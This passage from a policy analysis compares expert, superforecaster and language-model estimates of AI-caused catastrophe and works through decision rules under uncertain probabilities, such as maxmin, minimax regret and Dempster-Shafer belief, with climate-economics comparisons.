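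Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Both did far better than members of the public, but the typical individual did no better than a simple rule that assumed nothing would change or that the current trend would continue. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, a large gain, but the medians still did not beat the trend rule.

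The institute also found almost no correlation between forecasters' accuracy on these questions and how worried they were about long-term risks. An official therefore can't choose between the 3% and 0.38% estimates by trusting whoever has the better record. The test is limited because only some of the 38 questions were about AI and all of them resolved within about three years.

The errors about AI still matter. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, reviewed forecasts covering the 18 months to October 2026 and also found that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, experts did somewhat better, and the leaders of AI companies slightly overestimated it. This doesn't show that superforecasters underestimate the danger too, but anyone whose low estimate of the danger depends on slow progress now has a reason to raise it.

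### Estimates from 2026

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes LEAP, a panel of 339 experts from industry, academia and elsewhere who make regular forecasts about AI. Between 19 May and 10 June 2026, the organisers asked the panel how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe that kills over a tenth of humanity within five years.

In September the Forecasting Research Institute launched a dashboard on which four leading AI models forecast similar events. Its *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) presents the models' first answers alongside LEAP's. Two other projects asked about a broader event that includes permanent disempowerment. The *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk* covers 59 people who attended a summit on existential risk. In *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, Kauk (2026) asked 241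 language models the 2023 researchers' question.

| Who answered | Event caused by AI | Deadline | Median |
|---|---|---|---:|
| LEAP experts, May–June 2026 | Over 10% of humanity dies within five years | 2030 | 0.3% |
| | | 2050 | 2% |
| | | 2100 | 5% |
| Four AI models, September 2026 | Over 10% of humanity dies | 2030 | 0.47% |
| | | 2050 | 6% |
| | | 2100 | 12.3% |
| AI safety leaders, February 2026 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment | 2100 | 25% |
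| 241 language models, November 2026 | Extinction or similar disempowerment | None | 10% |
| AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or similar disempowerment | None | 5% |

In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, LEAP's experts think catastrophe is much more likely if AI improves quickly. Their median estimate of the chance of catastrophe by 2100 is 2% if AI is still only a capable assistant in 2030, and 10% if it can match or surpass the best humans at mental and physical work by then. Optimists and pessimists agreed that fast progress leaves society less time to adapt, but some expected smaller disasters to prompt protective laws before one killed a tenth of humanity.

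Superforecasters usually give lower probabilities than experts, but they gave higher ones for those smaller disasters. The median superforecaster gave a 70% chance that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050, and the median expert gave 62%. So the superforecasters' low figures for extinction don't come from a belief that AI is safe.

The safety leaders' 25% comes from people who had mostly already decided that AI risk was worth devoting their careers to, as the survey's organisers acknowledge. Their answers ranged from 5% to 95%, and they interpreted the question in different ways. One respondent didn't count a future as disempowerment if human preferences still had a major influence on it, while another asked how much control most people have over their lives even now.

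Expert groups can seem to contradict each other because they use different thresholds for catastrophe. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* reports that 272 experts gave at least a 10% chance of catastrophic outcomes within five years for 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk, while LEAP's figure is 0.3% by 2030. In the MIT study, a catastrophe could mean a million deaths, $100 billion in losses or the collapse of democratic norms. LEAP's threshold is the death of a tenth of humanity, and many events could meet one of the MIT criteria without killing nearly that many people.

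Small differences in procedure also matter. After readers pointed out an error concerning how one LEAP question had asked for a forecast, the organisers revised the report and the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*. The 2023 researcher survey was less sensitive to procedure. AI Impacts' *FAQ* reports that the survey asked about outcomes like extinction in four ways, three of which gave a median of 5% and one a median of 10%. But answers to a companion question about dates were much less stable. Sarma and colleagues note that the survey gave 2047 as the date for machines that could outperform humans at every task, while a similar survey one year earlier had given 2060.

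AI models may soon be the cheapest source of such estimates. On ordinary forecasting questions, they are now about as good as the best humans. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, says specialised AI forecasters match or beat top humans, while Wilson (2026), in *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone*, reports that professionals were narrowly ahead in a spring tournament. Alexander notes that researchers still need to learn how far this skill extends to other kinds of question, such as what would happen if some condition held.

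Agreement among models is weak evidence, however. In Kauk's study, the middle 90% of models gave answers between 3.5% and 15.8%, while the middle 90% of human researchers ranged from 0% to 70%. Averaging people's answers improves accuracy when they make different mistakes, but language models learn from much of the same text, including published surveys of experts. In the study, 18% of the models' explanations referred to experts, surveys or forecasts. Kauk concludes that the models' answers are unlikely to be independent judgements, so 241 answers may provide little more evidence than one.

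### The case against using these numbers

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, think governments should not base policy on any of these figures. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), they argue that a forecaster has only three ways to convince a sceptic, and that all three fail for human extinction from AI.

One way to estimate a probability is to count similar cases. Insurers can price a driver's risk because they have records of similar drivers, and their estimates might vary by about 20% depending on which records they use. For human extinction caused by AI, people have suggested animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and deadly accidents as comparisons. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that none of these shows whether developers can build superintelligent AI or would lose control of it.

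Another way to estimate a risk is to calculate it from a trusted theory. Astronomers can do this for asteroids, because they have seen thousands of small impacts and understand how size relates to frequency. No comparable theory covers technological progress and government.

That leaves personal judgement. A forecaster's good record is little evidence of accuracy on very small probabilities, as Narayanan and Kapoor show with a thought experiment. One forecaster always states the true probability. Another does the same but never goes below 1%. If true probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 100%, the two forecasters differ on only one question in a hundred, and then only slightly.

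The difference in their average logarithmic scores is then about 0.01², or one in 10,000. Luck makes each forecaster's score vary by roughly 0.3 per question, which shrinks to 0.3/√*N* in the average over *N* questions. The difference stands out only when *N* is around 1/0.01⁴, or a hundred million. With the Brier score, the difference is about 0.01³, so *N* must be around a trillion. A forecaster could therefore overstate a one-in-a-million risk ten-thousand-fold and keep an excellent record.

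This part of the argument is weaker than it looks, because the two forecasters in the thought experiment answer different questions. If they answer the same ones, most of the luck cancels out and roughly 100,000 questions are enough under the logarithmic score. If the organisers ask only about events with a true chance below 1%, about 1,000 questions are enough, since around five of those events would happen and the second forecaster would expect ten. Such a test is feasible, but it couldn't show that skill in forecasting other rare events carries over to AI extinction, so the lack of similar cases is the stronger objection.

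Narayanan and Kapoor also give reasons to expect estimates to be too high. People who believe AI will change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting. Anyone unsure of a small probability also has a reason to round up, because the logarithmic score penalizes a figure that is far too low more than one that is far too high.

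Their deeper objection is political. A government that restricts what people may do owes them a justification, and a reasonable opponent doesn't have to accept "a panel said 3%" as one. They do support forecasts of milestones, such as AI's effect on jobs, where forecasters can build up a record, and Narayanan is one of LEAP's co-authors.

### Replies

Defenders of these forecasts answer that people who avoid numbers still make estimates. Narayanan and Kapoor want policies that help even if the risk is "negligible", which readers could take to mean one in a hundred or one in a billion. In December 2021, while commentators disagreed about whether a Russian attack on Ukraine was likely, users of the forecasting site Metaculus put the chance of an invasion before 2023 at 34%. By 11 February 2022 they had raised it to 70%, and the invasion began 13 days later. Readers could see how much the estimate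 had risen, which a phrase like "a distinct possibility" wouldn't have shown. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that forecasting works in geopolitics, so the example supports using numbers in general more than using them for extinction.

Stating a probability as a number also makes it possible to spot contradictions that a word like "negligible" would hide. Suppose an official puts the chance of AI catastrophe at one in a million, gives a 1% chance to an AI-aided attack that shuts down the national power grid for a day, and would raise the estimate of catastrophe to one in a thousand after such an attack. Those three figures can't all be right, because 1% of one in a thousand is one in 100,000, which is already ten times the original estimate.

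Bayesians give a more basic reply, which is that acting implies a probability. A government that leaves developers alone is treating the danger as small enough to accept, whether or not it names a figure. Karger similarly says in the 2024 interview that politicians who debate AI risk already assume it is big enough to matter, and that a published estimate gives critics something definite to disagree with.

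Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti, who developed this view in the 1920s and 1930s, supported it with an argument about bets. Someone who pays 30 cents for a ticket worth $1 if it rains, and 80 cents for a ticket worth $1 if it doesn't, has spent $1.10 and will get back exactly $1. People whose betting odds follow the rules of probability can't lose money this way.

The betting argument shows that a person's probabilities should be consistent with each other, but not that they are accurate. A sceptic who puts the probability of catastrophe at 0.12% and a worried researcher who puts it at 20% can both be consistent. Also, not every choice reveals a probability. Ellsberg's players made choices that no single probability could explain, and an official may pick the Halt because its worst outcome is the least bad, without thinking catastrophe likely.

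The political objection is harder to answer with probabilities. A reader who commented on Narayanan and Kapoor's essay asked whether uncertainty also counts against their own argument. If nobody can estimate the risk, it is hard to see how Narayanan and Kapoor can be confident that restricting AI would increase it. They put the burden of proof on people who want restrictions, because restrictions limit freedom. Whether that is fair depends on whether having no rule is a neutral starting point, and people who fear that developers are putting everyone in danger will say it isn't.

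Narayanan and Kapoor are right that an unexplained figure can't justify a costly law on its own. But they go too far in saying that policymakers should ignore surveys of researchers. An official can use even a poor estimate to check whether the decision depends on the exact number.

### Where the number changes the decision

In the licensing example, let *p* be the probability that AI would prove catastrophic without a rule. The average losses are:

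- No rule: 1,000*p*
- Staged rule: 400*p* + 10(1 − *p*), or 10 + 390*p*
- Halt: 100*p* + 60(1 − *p*), or 60 + 40*p*

Having no rule gives the same average loss as the Staged rule when 1,000*p* = 10 + 390*p*, which gives *p* = 10/610, or about 1.6%. The Staged rule and the Halt are equal when 10 + 390*p* = 60 + 40*p*, which gives *p* = 50/350, or about 14.3%. Having no rule is therefore best when *p* is below 1.6%, the Staged rule is best between 1.6% and 14.3%, and the Halt is best above that.

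The officials don't have to choose between 3% and 10%, since both favour the Staged rule, but they do have to choose a deadline. Taken at face value, LEAP's 0.3% by 2030 favours No rule, while the same experts' 2% by 2050 favours the Staged rule. The officials also have to choose between the median and the mean. The 1,321 researchers in the 2023 survey gave a median of 5%, which favours the Staged rule, but a minority of very high answers pulled the mean up to 16.2%, which favours the Halt.

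The same problem arises when officials combine the final medians of the two camps in the eight-week project, which were 0.12% and 20%. The arithmetic mean, 10.1%, suits an official who thinks that exactly one camp is right, with an even chance of each.

The alternative is to take the geometric mean of the two groups' odds. Odds are the chance that the event happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so they are about 0.0012 for the sceptics and 0.25 for the concerned group. The square root of their product is about 0.0173, which converts back to a probability of 1.7%. This method suits an official who thinks both camps are making rough judgements from the same evidence and may be wrong by a large factor in either direction. Another advantage is that if new evidence triples everyone's odds, the combined odds also triple.

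Both results favour the Staged rule, but 1.7% is only just above the threshold. At 1.7%, the average losses are about 17.0 for No rule and 16.6 for the Staged rule, which is almost a tie. If an analyst took the geometric mean of the two probabilities instead of their odds, the result would be 1.5%, and No rule would have the lower average loss. That shortcut is a mistake, because it gives 89% for the chance of no catastrophe, and 1.5% and 89% don't add up to 100%.

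Officials don't have to weight the camps equally either. With the arithmetic mean, the Staged rule is best as long as the concerned camp gets between about 8% and 71% of the weight. With the geometric mean of odds, the range is about 49% to 92%. An official who trusts the sceptics slightly more would therefore choose the Staged rule under one method and No rule under the other, and more polling wouldn't settle which method to use.

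None of the survey questions matches the table exactly, because these forecasters, like the two camps, allow for future rules. If someone forecasts 1% and thinks governments will prevent half of the catastrophes that would otherwise happen, the right figure for the table is 2%, which changes the best choice from No rule to the Staged rule. LEAP's figures could also be too low for the table because its question leaves out a lasting loss of human control in which few people die.

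Officials could avoid some of this by describing the event from their own table and asking experts whether its probability is below 1.6%, above 14.3% or in between. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026) reports a survey of US national security professionals that took a similar approach. A majority put the risk of an AI-caused catastrophe at or above the level they would accept to keep pursuing global leadership in AI.

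## Deciding with a range of probabilities

The officials in the licensing example may end up with two estimates they can't reconcile, such as the 0.12% and 20% medians from the eight-week project. They can then assess each option at every probability from 0.12% to 20% instead of merging the two estimates into one. The examples below use those two figures for the first column of the licensing table and ignore the fact that the forecasters allowed for future rules.

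An official who keeps a range of probabilities, such as 0.12% to 20%, doesn't judge how likely each value in it is. Economists describe such a person as having a set of probabilities. If the official instead thought every value equally likely, they would get an average of about 10% and could use it like any other probability.

Strict Bayesians think this is a mistake, but Savage was cautious about his own theory. Millner, Dietz and Heal (2012) point out in *Scientific Ambiguity and Climate Policy* that he thought it suited only "small worlds", where a person can imagine every contingency in advance. They also note that people often stick to Ellsberg's pattern of choices after learning that it breaks Savage's rules. People often do change their answers in the Allais paradox, another famous violation, once they see the problem.

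### Four rules

Let *L(a, p)* be the average loss of option *a* when the probability is *p*. Regret here compares the options' average losses at the same *p*.

| Option | Average loss at 0.12% | Average loss at 20% | Largest regret in the range |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| No rule | 1.2 | 200 | 132 |
| Staged rule | 10.5 | 88 | 20 |
| Halt | 60.0 | 68 | 59 |

The most cautious of the four rules judges each option by its highest average loss anywhere in the range:

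- Choose *a* to minimise the maximum of *L(a, p)* over all *p* in the set.

The worst averages are 200, 88 and 68, so under this rule the official chooses the Halt. The rule is less cautious than comparing the worst outcomes (1,000, 400 and 100), because the official still averages over outcomes and is cautious only about which probability is right.

The economists Gilboa and Schmeidler gave this rule its mathematical basis in *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior*. They proved that anyone whose choices meet five conditions acts as if they had a set of probabilities and followed the rule. One condition is that hedging never hurts. Suppose a player facing Ellsberg's urn is indifferent between betting on black and betting on yellow. If a fair coin decides which bet the player gets, the chance of winning is 1/3 whatever the mix of balls, and the player must like the coin flip at least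 as much as either bet.

The rule also explains Ellsberg's pattern. Red is a safer bet than black because the chance of drawing red is always 1/3, while the chance of drawing black could be as low as 0. "Black or yellow" is safer than "red or yellow" because its chance is always 2/3, while the chance of "red or yellow" could be as low as 1/3.

The rule is awkward in the licensing example because all three options do worst at 20%. An official who follows it therefore acts exactly like someone who believes the 20% figure, and the sceptics' estimate has no effect. That would change if an option did worst when AI is safe. For example, if the official thought delayed medicines raised the Halt's loss in the second column from 60 to 130, the Halt's worst average, also about 130, would be at the sceptics' end of the range, and the Staged rule would win.

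A less pessimistic approach gives some weight to the best case as well. Bardier, Dong-Xuan and Nguyen (2024), in *Hoping for the best while preparing for the worst*, trace this idea to the economist Leonid Hurwicz in 1951. With a weight *α* between 0 and 1, the rule is:

- Choose *a* to minimise *α* × (highest *L(a, p)*) + (1 − *α*) × (lowest *L(a, p)*).

The Staged rule is the best option when the weight on the worst case is between about 0.08 and 0.71. Having no rule is best below that range, and the Halt is best above it. These limits are the same as for the arithmetic mean of the two camps' forecasts, because every option does best at 0.12% and worst at 20%. Choosing *α* is therefore the same as deciding how much to trust the concerned camp, so the officials still face the disagreement they were trying to avoid.

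Regret offers a way to take both camps seriously without choosing a weight:

- Choose *a* to minimise the maximum of *L(a, p)* − (lowest loss of any option at *p*) over all *p* in the set.

At 20% the Halt is best, so No rule has a regret of 200 − 68 = 132 and the Staged rule has 20. At 0.12% No rule is best, and the Halt has a regret of about 59. The Staged rule wins because it is close to the best option whichever camp is right. The weakness of comparing regrets is that an option's regret depends on the other options on the list. Adding an option that does very well at one end of the range can raise the others' regrets and change their order, even though their losses stay the same.

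The fourth rule comes from Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji (2005), in *A Smooth Model of Decision Making under Ambiguity*. It gives each probability in the set a weight, as a Bayesian would, but counts high average losses more than proportionally. They state it in terms of benefits. For losses it becomes:

- Choose *a* to minimise the sum of *wᵢ* × *ψ*(*L(a, pᵢ)*), where *wᵢ* is the weight on probability *pᵢ* and *ψ* is a function that rises more and more steeply.

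If *ψ* is a straight line, the decision rule gives the ordinary Bayesian answer. Suppose instead that the officials give 0.12% and 20% equal weight and square the losses. The Staged rule then scores (10.5² + 88²)/2 and the Halt scores (60² + 68²)/2. The square roots of these scores are about 63 and 64, so the Staged rule is slightly better. No rule is much worse, at 141. If the officials cube the losses instead, the cube roots of the scores are about 70 for the Staged rule and 64 for the Halt, so the Halt is better. As *ψ* gets steeper, the decision rule approaches Gilboa and Schmeidler's.

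This model usefully separates what people believe from how much they dislike unknown probabilities. If two officials agreed on the weights but chose differently because one squares and the other cubes, they would at least know what they disagreed about. But the model requires weights, which an official with no view of the two camps can't supply. In *Model and Predictive Uncertainty*, Denti and Pomatto (2022) later gave the model a new foundation and studied the special case where the decision maker thinks data could in principle reveal the true probabilities. That case suits repeated events better than a catastrophe that may happen once.

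### Why regret gives two answers

Officials can also calculate regret without probabilities, by comparing the options within each column of the original table. If AI would be catastrophic, the Halt is best with a loss of 100, so the regrets are 900 for No rule and 300 for the Staged rule. If it would not, No rule is best with no loss, so the regrets are 10 for the Staged rule and 60 for the Halt. The largest regret is 900 for No rule, 300 for the Staged rule and 60 for the Halt, so this time the Halt is the best option.

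The answer changes because dropping the probabilities has the same effect as widening the range to 0–100%. The Halt's largest regret hardly changes, since it comes from the case where AI is safe, and the range already went down to 0.12%. The Staged rule's largest regret comes from the highest probability of catastrophe, so it rises from 20 when that probability can't exceed 20% to 300 when catastrophe could be certain.

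With the lower end fixed at 0.12%, the Staged rule has the smallest maximum regret when the upper end is between about 3% and 31%. Above 31%, the Halt does. Saying "we know nothing about the probability" gives a 100% chance of catastrophe the same standing in this calculation as a 1% chance. If officials are confident that the chance is below 31%, they have a good reason to use that limit even if they can agree on nothing else.

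### Belief and Plausibility

A range shows how far apart the estimates are but not how much evidence is behind them. One expert may say 25% after finding strong evidence on both sides, and another may say 25% with almost no evidence. *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026), a brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, proposes recording this difference with two measures from Dempster-Shafer theory. Belief is the weight of evidence for a claim, and plausibility is one minus the weight of evidence against it.

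Lohn explains Belief and Plausibility with a six-sided die. You have seen three sides, one with a star and two blank. At least one of the six sides has a star, so your Belief in rolling a star is 1/6, and at least two are blank, so the Plausibility is 4/6. If you had to give a single probability, you might say 1/3, because a third of the sides you have seen have stars. The gap between 1/6 and 4/6 comes from the three sides you haven't seen, and it would disappear if you saw them.

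An expert on AI could give three numbers that add up to one: their certainty that a catastrophe will happen, their certainty that it won't, and their ignorance. For the die these are [1/6, 2/6, 3/6]. The ignorance figure matters most when the evidence is indirect. In one of Lohn's examples, a witness who is 80% reliable accuses Colonel Mustard of murder. The accusation supports his guilt with a weight of 0.8. The other 0.2 counts as ignorance rather than evidence of his innocence, because the jury has learned nothing if the witness is unreliable.

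Lohn turns the three numbers into a probability by dividing the certainty of catastrophe by the sum of the two certainties, which leaves out ignorance. Both [0.25, 0.75, 0] and [0.001, 0.003, 0.996] give 25%. The first expert has complete evidence and thinks it mostly points away from catastrophe, while the second has hardly any evidence and can't rule catastrophe out. Both would give the same answer in a survey that covered only probability, even though a government might respond to the first by buying protection and to the second by paying for research.

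Experts can also give very different probabilities while agreeing about how strong the case for catastrophe is. At the start of the 2023 project, the sceptics' median was 0.1% and the concerned group's was 25%, a 250-fold difference. Lohn shows that both figures could come from the same Belief:

| Group | Certain of catastrophe (Belief) | Certain of no catastrophe | Ignorance | Probability | Plausibility |
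|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Sceptics | 0.0005 | 0.4995 | 0.5 | 0.1% | 0.50 |
| Concerned | 0.0005 | 0.0015 | 0.998 | 25% | 1.00 |

If these were the real judgements, the two groups would agree on the evidence for catastrophe but disagree about the evidence against it. The sceptics would think they had good reasons to expect safety, while the concerned group would think almost nobody knew anything.

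These numbers are hypothetical, and Lohn doubts that they describe the two groups. The concerned participants pointed to extinctions caused by more intelligent species, so they probably saw more evidence for catastrophe than the sceptics. The 250-fold gap also depends on how Lohn converts the numbers. If an analyst instead split each group's ignorance evenly between catastrophe and no catastrophe, the same judgements would give about 25% for the sceptics and 50% for the concerned group, only a twofold difference.

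### Combining two experts

Suppose one expert is 15% certain of catastrophe and another is 20% certain. To combine these estimates, an analyst first has to decide what the remaining 85% and 80% mean. If those remainders represent pure ignorance, neither expert has any evidence against catastrophe, and each expert's evidence strengthens the case for it. The combined Belief is 1 − 0.85 × 0.8, or 0.32, and the Plausibility is 1.

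If the remainders are evidence against catastrophe, the experts partly contradict each other. Multiplying their numbers gives three parts:

- Both point to catastrophe: 0.15 × 0.2 = 0.03.
- Both point to no catastrophe: 0.85 × 0.8 = 0.68.
- They conflict: 0.15 × 0.8 + 0.85 × 0.2 = 0.29.

Dempster's rule discards the conflicting 0.29 and scales up the rest so that it sums to 1. Belief in catastrophe becomes 0.03/0.71, or about 0.042, and Plausibility is the same because no ignorance is left. Yager's rule treats the conflict as a sign that the experts know less than they think, and moves the 0.29 to ignorance. Belief is then 0.03 and Plausibility is 0.32.

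The choice of combination rule could decide the licensing policy. At either 15% or 20%, the Halt has the lowest average loss, so both experts would favour it. At the 4.2% given by Dempster's rule, the Staged rule has the lowest average loss, though neither expert would have chosen it alone. If the officials treat Yager's result as a range from 3% to 32%, the Halt is again the best option, with both the lowest worst-case average loss and the lowest maximum regret.

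The combined estimate of 4.2% is lower than either expert's estimate (15% and 20%), which makes sense if the experts have independent evidence and both started from even odds. Each then found evidence that pointed towards safety, and two such findings are stronger than one. If both had started from 1%, their evidence would have pointed towards danger, and Bayes' theorem would combine the same two estimates into about 81%. Few people would say that an AI catastrophe starts out 50% likely, so an analyst who uses Dempster's rule on ordinary probabilities needs to defend that assumption.

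The rules give more similar results when the analyst thinks the experts are only partly reliable. Lohn treats each expert as 30% reliable, which multiplies their certainties by 0.3 and adds the rest to ignorance. Dempster's rule then gives a Belief of 0.078 and a Plausibility of 0.58, and Yager's gives 0.076 and 0.59.

Both rules assume that the experts have separate evidence. AI researchers mostly read the same papers and study the same models, so a second expert's opinion may not add new information. Lohn suggests logarithmic pooling for that case, which raises each expert's number to a power that reflects the expert's weight and then multiplies the results. With two equally weighted experts, this is close to an average. The partly reliable pair would get a Belief of 0.052, between their individual figures of 0.045 and 0.06. Logarithmic pooling seems the better default for AI surveys unless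 the organisers can show that their experts have separate evidence.

Lohn accepts that it is a serious shortcoming to have several rules that give different answers, and that some combinations produce paradoxes. Suppose one expert gives 99% to "no serious harm" and 1% to "AI takeover", while another gives 99% to "a deadly accident without takeover" and 1% to "AI takeover". Takeover is the only outcome they both allow, so Dempster's rule makes it certain, even though both experts thought it very unlikely. Yager's rule gives takeover a Belief of 0.0001 and assigns the rest to ignorance.

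The computer scientist Judea Pearl, a frequent critic of the theory, raised a more basic problem, which Lohn acknowledges. Belief and Plausibility can't always be read as the lowest and highest possible probabilities, and combining conflicting sources can make that reading invalid. The officials need real limits on the probability to use the four decision rules. Pearl did agree that the two measures are a rich language for describing evidence, and that may be their best use here. Lohn recommends that policymakers keep asking for a probability, and also ask how strong the evidence is for the outcome and how strong it is against it. The answers would be as subjective as the probability, and experts have had less practice at giving them.

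### What climate economists found

Climate economists have used decision rules of this kind for longer, often with a model called DICE. William Nordhaus developed it to link economic growth to emissions, warming and the resulting damage, and economists use it to estimate how much to spend on cutting emissions (Cai, 2025, *Modeling Uncertainty in Integrated Assessment Models*).

The economist van der Ploeg (2017) compared the benefits of having a carbon tax and having none, as percentages of world GDP. If climate science is right, the tax gives 17% and no tax gives 0%. If climate deniers are right, the figures are 34% and 41%. The tax has the better worst case, 17% against 0%. It also has the smaller maximum regret, because imposing it needlessly loses 7 points and wrongly rejecting it loses 17. The worst-case and regret rules therefore both favour the tax, whereas they favour different options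 in the licensing example with its 20% ceiling.

*Communicating Trade-offs amid Controversial Science* (Iverson, 2012) applied several decision rules, including minimax regret, to DICE, assuming that nobody could assign probabilities to the competing climate models. The method balances the mistake of doing too little against the mistake of doing too much. Doing too little turned out to be enough worse to make a strong case against continued inaction. *Precaution and proportionality in the management of global environmental change* (Iverson and Perrings, 2012) used similar tools to help negotiators judge whether the cost of a precaution is proportionate to the protection it provides.

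Minimax regret can also handle disagreements about values. Nicholas Stern and Nordhaus differed over how much to discount harm to future generations. Harm in 200 years keeps about 82% of its weight at Stern's rate of 0.1% a year, but about 5% at Nordhaus's 1.5%. Iverson (2013), in *Minimax regret discounting*, treated the right discount rate as unknown. The policy with the smallest maximum regret behaved as if the rate fell over time, reaching Stern's in just under 200 years. *Minimax-Regret Climate Policy with Deep Uncertainty in Climate Modeling and Intergenerational Discounting* applied minimax regret to uncertainty about both climate models and the discount rate. The method favoured a discount rate of 2% and kept warming below 2°C for most of the parameter values tested.

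Millner and colleagues tested the smooth model using 20 published probability distributions for climate sensitivity, which is how much the world eventually warms if carbon dioxide doubles. Malte Meinshausen and colleagues had collected the distributions from separate studies. The studies disagreed, and because they drew on overlapping data, nobody could say objectively which was best. Millner's team gave all 20 equal weight and compared business as usual with a policy designed to limit carbon dioxide to twice its pre-industrial level.

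The effect of disliking unknown probabilities depended on the damage assumed at high temperatures. In standard DICE, 5°C of warming costs 6.5% of GDP, and the dislike made little difference. With a steeper damage curve from the economist Martin Weitzman, 5°C costs 25%. At the 0.1% discount rate, the policy was then worth a permanent increase in consumption of about 20% to a planner who was neutral about unknown probabilities, and about 45% to one who strongly disliked them. The probabilities came from the scientific literature, but the size of the effect depended mostly on the damage curve, which rests on very little data at such temperatures.

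Disliking unknown probabilities can favour either stricter or looser policy. AlphaGalileo's *Multiple climate ambiguities and optimal carbon emission abatement decisions* describes a newer model in which the best policy cuts emissions by 51.49% if the planner ignores the fact that probabilities are unknown. Aversion to unknown climate sensitivity raises the cut to 56.93%, and aversion to unknown economic damage raises it to 54.11%. Aversion to the unknown cost of cutting emissions lowers it to 48.79%. Similarly, an official who dislikes not knowing how dangerous AI is will lean towards the Halt, but one who dislikes not knowing how many cures a Halt would delay may lean against it.

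Sometimes the choice of rule hardly matters. In a study summarised by the business school EDHEC (2023), three rules that use no probabilities and one that allows for aversion to unknown probabilities all recommended gradual emissions cuts. But when the researchers added even a little uncertainty about the damage curve, some rules recommended faster cuts.

In 2009 Weitzman showed that a calculation of average losses can fail to give a finite answer when a probability distribution has a "fat tail", meaning that the chance of an extreme outcome falls slowly as the outcome gets worse. Suppose there is a 1 in 100 chance of losing 100, a 1 in 1,000 chance of losing 1,000, and so on. Each step adds 1 to the average loss, so the average grows without limit. Weitzman reached a similar result by combining fat tails with a standard assumption about how much people suffer as their consumption approaches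 zero. Under his assumptions, society should be willing to pay almost anything to avoid the risk of extreme outcomes.

Nordhaus replied that this holds only in the special case where people are strongly averse to risk, the tail is very fat, and society can't learn about the danger and act in time. If governments can see extreme warming coming and cut emissions, the worst outcomes become much less likely. He also objected that the same reasoning would justify unlimited spending on every remote threat with a fat tail, including asteroids.

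Both arguments apply to the licensing example. The table's worst loss of 1,000 is an invented number. If every loss in the first column were a hundred times larger, the Staged rule would have a lower average loss than No rule even at the sceptics' 0.12% (about 58, compared with 120). So anyone who thinks extinction is vastly worse than other disasters can't treat a low probability as a reason to do nothing. Nordhaus's third condition is also central to the decision about AI, because people who expect warning signs and time to respond have less reason to choose a Halt now.

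None of the climate results shows that these rules lead to better decisions, since nobody has seen how the rejected policies would have turned out. The results also depend on the models. Pindyck (2013), in *Climate Change Policy*, called models of this type "close to useless" for policy analysis because modellers arbitrarily choose inputs, such as the discount rate, that have huge effects. Using a range of probabilities doesn't fix that if every model in the set relies on the same bad guess.

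### Plans that come apart

The main theoretical objection to ranges is that people who use them may make a plan and later refuse to carry it out. In Ellsberg's urn, for example, a player who follows Gilboa and Schmeidler's rule prefers a bet on "black or yellow", which has a known 2/3 chance of winning, to a bet on "red or yellow". Someone then draws a ball and announces that it isn't yellow. The player now holds a bet on black and can pay a small fee to swap it for a bet on red.

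The urn holds 30 red balls and anywhere from 0 to 60 black ones. Given that the ball isn't yellow, the chance of black could be as low as 0, while the chance of red is at least 1/3, so the player pays to swap. If the ball had been yellow, both bets would have won. The player therefore gets the same result as "red or yellow", the bet they rejected at the start, minus a fee. A Bayesian with a single probability who updates it in the usual way can't lose money like this.

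This is a serious problem for policies that are carried out in steps, such as the Staged rule. A government might plan to approve a model if it passes a test, but once the model has passed, the government's decision rule could require it to refuse. Developers who expected this would have less reason to trust the plan.

There are three main responses to these reversals, and each has a drawback. The player could make a plan at the start and stick to it, which requires ignoring how the choice looks later. The player could also use a set of probabilities built to avoid reversals. Larry Epstein and Martin Schneider worked out how to do this in 2003 for a fixed schedule of information. But in the urn, the chance of yellow and the chance of black among the non-yellow balls would have to vary independently. The set would then include cases where black and yellow don't add up to 60 balls, though the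 player knows they do. The third response is to change the rule. Klibanoff and colleagues later developed a version of the smooth model that values each plan backwards from its final step, so that the best plan today is still the best tomorrow. Millner and colleagues used it for their climate results, but they had to fix the learning in advance because a model that included learning about all 20 distributions was too complex to solve.

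### Who sets the range

Under a worst-case rule, one person's forecast can determine the result. The range from 0.12% to 20% uses the two camps' medians, but individual forecasts in the 2023 project ran from 0.0001% to 55%. With that wider range, the Staged rule's largest regret rises from 20 to about 143 while the Halt's stays near 60, so officials minimizing their largest regret would also choose the Halt. A single forecast of 55% would be enough to cause this change. If the officials averaged 22 forecasts with a mean of about 10%, adding a forecast of 55% would raise the average by only two points.

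This gives people a reason to exaggerate. A campaigner who wants a Halt only has to get one very high estimate into the set. A company that wants no rule would have to keep every high estimate out, so it might try to influence who sits on the panel.

Officials can reduce the problem by deciding how to set the range before they see any forecasts, for example by using the middle 80% of answers from a named group. This could exclude the forecast of the one person who has noticed something important, so officials should read the reasons behind an extreme forecast before they drop it. They can also report the upper limit of the range at which the preferred option changes, which in the licensing example is about 14% for the worst-case rule and 31% for the regret rule. They would then only have to argue about whether a probability above those limits is credible, which is a narrower question than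 what the probability is.

### When the range is too wide to choose

A stricter approach ranks one option above another only if it does better at every probability in the set. With a range of 0.12% to 20%, this approach ranks no option above any other. The range contains both thresholds from the earlier calculation, 1.6% and 14.3%, as well as 6.25%, where the ranking of No rule and the Halt reverses.

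Bardier and colleagues propose a less demanding test, which ranks one option above another if both its best case and its worst case are better. In many problems this test ranks more options than the strict approach does. It doesn't help here, because No rule ranks first and the Halt last when options are compared by their best cases, and the order reverses when they are compared by their worst cases.

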